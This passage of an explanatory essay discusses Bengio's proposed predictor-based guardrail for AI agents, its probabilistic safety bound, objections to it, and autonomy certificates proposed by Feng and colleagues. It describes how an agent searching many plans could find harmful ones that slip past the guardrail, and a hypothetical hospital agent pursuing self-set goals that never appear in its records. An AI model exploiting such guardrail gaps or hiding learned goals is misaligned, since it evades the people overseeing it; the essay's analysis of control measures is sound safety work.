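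Training would also never reward the system for what happens after people use its predictions, so the system would have no incentive to make self-fulfilling ones. For example, if it forecast an insulin shortage and the forecast set off panic buying that emptied the shelves, training would not reward it for being right.

The predictor could then serve as a guardrail for an agent. It would compare the odds of harm if the agent acts with the odds if it doesn't:

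excess risk = log(odds of harm if the agent acts) − log(odds of harm if it does not)

The software blocks an action if the excess is above a set threshold. Suppose the predictor puts the chance of a patient being harmed at 2 per cent if the hospital agent changes suppliers and 0.5 per cent if it keeps the current one. The odds of harm are about four times as high with the change, so the excess is the natural logarithm of four, or about 1.4. People would still have to choose the threshold, since a threshold of 1 would block the change and a threshold of 2 would allow it.

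A guardrail is useful only if the predictor is honest. Bengio and colleagues therefore prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose use, even behind the guardrail, would carry too high a risk of a specified harm:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

They group all possible predictors by how well they do on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, before training has favoured any of them. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. If C were also a billion, the limit would be 1, so it wouldn't rule anything out.

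The argument therefore depends on both numbers being small. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect C to be modest because nothing in training favours that pattern. These arguments are plausible, but they are not based on measurements of a working system. The paper also specifies what the labelling of records must achieve but does not provide a finished method.

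### Objections to the predictor

One objection is that predicting and acting are not sharply separate. In a LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a commenter points out that a program trained to rate chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as someone plays the moves it rates highest. Another participant replies that an agent's outputs are dangerous because training selects them for bringing about certain outcomes, whereas a predictor's answers depend on what is true, regardless of what people do with them. This difference is real, but it offers less protection if people carry out every plan the system gives them.

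*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* gives the example of someone asking how to cure cancer, where one step in the honest answer is to build an AI agent to work on it. The guardrail might catch the danger, but only if it recognised what that agent would do.

A more practical difficulty is that companies want agents. In an interview with Wiblin in April 2026, Bengio said that the same predictor could be turned into one. Software would use it to estimate how likely each possible action was to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then choose an action based on those estimates. People would set the goals, which would be open to inspection, so this design addresses self-set goals more directly than a limit on writing code does.

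Bengio believes similar mathematical guarantees will apply to the agent, but the proof in the July paper doesn't cover agents built around the predictor. An agent that searches through many actions could expose the predictor's rare mistakes. If the predictor wrongly approved one harmful plan in 10,000, an agent that considered a million harmful plans would find about 100 that passed, and the most effective plan might be among them. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the predictor with partly independent checks, which would help if they didn't all miss the same plans.

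Even a sound design could come too late. LawZero had raised about $35 million by the time of the interview, while building a version that matches the leading models would cost billions. Bengio says companies are too absorbed in competition to try a different approach. Wiblin suspects they would invest more if they expected it to produce more capable systems. The proof also doesn't cover misuse, and Bengio now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably a greater danger than accidental loss of control.

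### Rules about autonomy

A rule could limit what a system is able to do, how closely people supervise it or where its goals come from. A system can exceed one of these limits without exceeding the others. The company safety policies that Feng and colleagues discuss, from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, set thresholds partly by whether a system can complete certain tasks by itself, such as doing AI research or earning its own revenue. (Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, in February 2026.) Such a threshold can apply to a system that has only pursued assigned goals. The test in the European Union's Code of Practice concerns human control, not where a model's goals come from.

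In a passage quoted in *Annotated reply to Bengio's AI Scientists*, Bengio raises the stricter possibility of banning powerful autonomous systems that act in the world unless someone has proved them safe. This would put the burden of proof on developers. He acknowledges that getting companies and countries to comply is a political problem. Regulators would also have to decide what counts as proof.

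Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A developer would submit the agent, with evidence of how it behaves, to an outside body such as a government agency or a non-profit. That body would run its own tests and issue a certificate for that agent in that setting. The developer would need to renew the certificate after adding a tool or moving the agent to a different setting.

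To measure autonomy, testers would first let the agent work alone, then add human help in stages until the agent met a set standard. An agent that needed only human approvals would get a lower autonomy rating than one that needed no human help. But this test can confuse autonomy with skill. An incompetent agent that never asked for help would fail when working alone and could get a low rating, even though nobody was supervising it in practice.

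The certificates would also miss some self-set goals. The hospital agent that valued full shelves but needed approval for every order could qualify for a fourth-level certificate. Regulators could also require an agent to record which instruction each of its goals serves. That would help people find steps that no longer served the task, but a goal the agent learned in training might never appear in the record.
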